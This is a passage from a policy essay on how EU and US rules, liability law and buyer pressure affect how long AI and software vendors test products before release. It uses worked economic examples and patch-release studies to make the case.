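| EU Product Liability Directive | Vendor's losses | None |
| California's SB 53 | Published reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published reports | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | None |
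| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | None |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Minimum window, release gate | 60 to 90 days |

### Twenty business days in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, because these models could do serious harm on a large scale. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet those duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose another way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

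That chapter commits developers to giving evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives a number of days only in an example, which covers both the developer's own evaluators and outside ones. In that example, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of the risks it covers and most evaluation methods. A developer that allows ten days therefore doesn't automatically break the code, though it should be able to explain why ten were enough. Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the code requires 20 days, which is stronger than the code's wording.

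A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as an earlier model that has already passed the full process or was on sale before the code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that add no real risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that makes it more dangerous. A cheaper version of an existing model could qualify. The second is when the developer has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

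The code also lets a developer put a model on the market only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. But the developer writes and applies the criteria itself, so they can be lenient. The developer must settle its framework at least two weeks before launch, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the code. This makes it harder to relax the criteria at the last minute.

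By launch day, the developer must also send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and has already explained why it considers the risks acceptable. In 2025, companies published some system cards about that long after launch. The report must describe the access and resources that evaluators received, so the AI Office should be able to compare test windows, which the public can't do.

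These rules also apply after launch. If a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, the developer must repeat the full assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise, a developer could test a weak version of a hosted model for 20 days and replace it with a stronger one the following week.

There is little sign yet that the 20-day example has lengthened outside testing. The AI Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but some outside evaluators still had eight days or less in the first months of 2026. The developers' own teams may have had longer. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information and order recalls. Launches in 2027 will therefore give better evidence of whether the example has an effect.

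### A ban on shipping known flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, from 11 December 2027 manufacturers must sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" if their own risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. Under this requirement, a vendor that finds an exploitable flaw two days before a launch will have to fix it in time, remove the affected feature or postpone the launch. Microsoft had a similar internal rule, but its executives could grant exceptions.

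On its own, this ban could discourage testing. In the worked example with a cost of delay of 40 a week, the vendor tests for 9 weeks, finds 60 flaws and ships with 40 it doesn't know about, which the ban doesn't cover. Another week of testing would find about four more, and the vendor would have to repair any exploitable ones before shipping, so it may prefer to skip that week. To prevent this, the act also requires regular tests and a level of security appropriate to the product's risks, but it lets the vendor decide how long the tests should last.

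Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but makers of web browsers and operating systems need an outside assessment unless they follow an official standard in full. In one type of assessment, described on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, an outside laboratory examines the design and runs tests. It must refuse a certificate if the product does not meet the requirements.

The manufacturer still chooses the laboratory, which was Anderson's complaint about the Common Criteria. But the manufacturer must declare that it hasn't made the same application elsewhere, and laboratories must tell one another about refusals. This should make it harder to shop around for a lenient laboratory than under the Common Criteria. Buyers may still learn little, because the laboratory needs the manufacturer's permission to release its report.

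The act could cover a chatbot's phone app but not its website. Software that people use only through a web browser is not itself a covered product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live*. A program that users install is covered, along with any remote service by the same manufacturer that it needs to work.

AI browsers, which users install, raise a harder problem, because nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and more weeks of testing wouldn't change that. If regulators treat it as a known exploitable vulnerability, they could keep the products off the European market until someone solves it. If they accept that restricting the assistant reduces the risk enough, the act will mostly affect how much it can do at launch.

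One part of the act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and give fuller details within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They must also submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A company that fails to report can be fined €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

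These duties make a missed flaw more expensive because the vendor needs staff who can investigate and report at any hour, and from December 2027 it will generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years after the sale. This raises c2, the cost of a late repair in the release-time formula, and so favours longer testing.

### Proposals for a government gate

Under the EU's code, the developer decides whether its model passes. Some American proposals would involve the government in that decision. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing an advanced model, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so the minimum fine would not deter it by itself.

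Amodei's proposal of November 2026 combines a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days with a gate, since an agency could extend the wait. But an agency without enough skilled testers might extend waits only because it was behind. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter had a similar worry about Europe. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and recruit much faster.

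### Making the vendor pay for missed flaws

The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985, explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can be an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or personal data. The company is still liable even if its terms of service disclaim liability or a hacker exploited the flaw.

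The directive is stricter about ignorance than the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known flaws. A company can generally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge at the time, but not by saying that its own testers had only a week and didn't find it. A court may also presume that a product is defective if it broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the company withholds relevant evidence. Vendors therefore have a reason to test and to keep records of their tests.

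In the worked example, each missed flaw costs the vendor 11 to repair and costs users another 90. Users recover only part of their losses, because many never sue and others can't prove what caused the damage. The next table gives the vendor's best choice if it has to pay different shares of the 90.

| Share of users' losses the vendor pays | Weeks of testing if delay costs 10 a week | Flaws left | Weeks of testing if delay costs 40 a week | Flaws left |
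|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 10 | 9 | 40 |
| A tenth | 29 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Half | 40 | 2 | 26 | 7 |
| All | 46 | 1 | 32 | 4 |

Even if victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the vendor tests for about six weeks longer, whether delay costs it 10 or 40. The vendor would have to pay a third of users' losses for testing to return to 23 weeks, its length without a rival. Liability also applies to the rival. In the two-firm example, liability would only have to lower the payoff from brief testing by slightly more than 5 points for both firms to choose long testing.

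Full liability, however, can make the vendor test for too long, because users can sue over a flaw but not over the late arrival of a useful product. If each week of waiting costs users 40, as in the earlier example, the best testing time for everyone together is about 30 weeks. A vendor that bears a delay cost of only 10 and pays for all the harm would test for 46 weeks. In this example, the imperfect rule that makes it pay for a tenth of the harm leads to a testing time much closer to 30 weeks.

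Many legal claims depend on negligence instead, so a company pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a court considers 20 weeks of testing reasonable. A vendor under pressure from a rival would test for exactly 20 weeks, because it would then owe nothing. If it had to pay for all the harm regardless of care, it would test for 32 weeks. A negligence rule works like a minimum testing window, except that the vendor learns the required length only when somebody sues.

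The directive leaves out much of the harm that security flaws cause. Businesses can't claim under it for their own losses, so a company whose files leak through a prompt injection has to rely on its contract. People whose private messages become public can't claim either, unless they also suffer injury, property damage or lost data. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write malware, the victims may never find out which model it was.

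American courts have started to consider similar claims about chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a suit proceed against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used its chatbot heavily. The judge treated the app as a product for some of the claims. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. OpenAI faces several suits over deaths and mental health crises, including one in which the Raine family accuses it of cutting months of planned testing to a week.

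These suits concern harmful conversations rather than attacks, but they could also affect security testing. If a jury can hear that a company spent one week on a test that its staff had planned for months, the short test becomes a liability even before anyone proves which flaw it missed. But the suits may take years, and an executive who expects to leave in 18 months might care more about the launch than about a verdict in 2030.

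### Reports that buyers can read

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state. A developer can comply after a week of testing or after six months, provided it reports truthfully and follows its own published plan.

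New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its promises, which readers can't tell from a published report alone, but audits don't lengthen testing if the developer never promised to spend a set time on it.

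The White House accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors as well as internal controls. Six technology companies signed it, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. Its effect will depend on whether customers, investors or the government react when a company ignores it.

Reports lengthen testing only if someone uses them. None of these laws makes a developer publish the length of its test window or its testers' hours, which customers would need to compare products. Adding a table of both figures to every system card would take little work and would also help rivals coordinate to avoid rushing releases.

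Large buyers can ask for more than the law requires. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, security chief at the bank JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter telling software suppliers that competition had led them to put new features ahead of security, and asking them to reverse this. The letter resembled Gartner's 2001 advice to stop using Microsoft's web server, but it came directly from a customer. Unlike a person who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and can only cancel, a bank can write requirements into a contract and refuse to install a product that fails the bank's own tests.

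The United States has loosened its security requirements for software bought by the federal government. A 2022 policy required federal agencies to collect a signed statement from each software supplier that it had followed secure development practices. The form covered practices rather than hours of testing, and suppliers completed it themselves. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement and let each agency decide what to ask for. Agencies can still demand strong evidence, but suppliers may now face many different standards, or none, instead of a common one.

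### Evidence that outside pressure works

The best evidence concerns patches. People who find a flaw often tell the vendor privately and set a date for making it public. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90. After that date customers and attackers both know about the flaw, so the vendor has a strong reason to have a patch ready.

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that disclosing a flaw raised the vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. For example, raising a vendor's daily chance of finishing a patch from 2 percent to 5 percent would cut the average time from 50 days to 20. They also found that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had disclosed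 the flaw.

Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They used data from a US government vulnerability database, government warnings and vendors' websites. Vendors repaired flaws that exposed or altered information faster than flaws that only made a system unavailable. They conclude that suitable regulation can push vendors to improve security.

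Patch speed does not reliably show how long vendors test before release, as was also true in the browser studies. The evidence that outside pressure lengthens testing comes mainly from individual companies, such as Microsoft and Zoom. Researchers could learn more from the EU's code if the AI Office published how long testing lasted before and after enforcement began.

### Objections to fixed periods

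Developers may be able to meet a minimum period by waiting instead of testing. A developer could give evaluators a model for 20 days but limit their use of it so tightly that they complete no more than two days' work. The EU's code guards against this by also calling for enough computing power, staff and engineering support, and for access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Amodei's proposed wait would need similar conditions to guarantee any testing.

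Instead of a fixed testing period, lawmakers could require a result, such as 500 hours of expert testing without a universal jailbreak. Developers could then release well-protected models sooner but would have to hold back weak ones. However, this would also reward developers for hiring testers who don't find much. A fixed period is cruder, but outsiders can easily check it, and developers can't get ahead of rivals by testing for less than the minimum.

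Another objection is that such rules burden small firms. The Cyber Resilience Act has no exemption based on size, so a five-person company that sells an app may have to meet the same basic requirements as Google. The AI code, by contrast, lets small companies send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations. The experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, few of which would be small by ordinary standards.

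The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass this threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to raise it or find a better one. The exemption for models similar to earlier ones may favour established companies. To use it, a developer must know the earlier model in detail, and developers seldom know a competitor's model that well. A newcomer may therefore have to pay for a full outside evaluation when an established company releasing a similar model does not.

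Critics also argue that strict rules favour rivals in other countries. Both EU laws apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so an American or Chinese developer gains no advantage in the European market by being based elsewhere. But it could launch at home first and in Europe a month later, while a European developer that gives evaluators an extra four weeks before a worldwide launch loses those weeks in every market. Google did something similar with Bard, delaying its EU release over privacy concerns until July 2023, almost four months after its first public release.

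When a developer delays a European launch, Europeans benefit from getting a product that millions of people have already tried, but users elsewhere bear more of the risk. A delay doesn't protect Europeans if the model is open-weight, because they can download it the same day the developer publishes it abroad, whatever the AI Office thinks of the testing.
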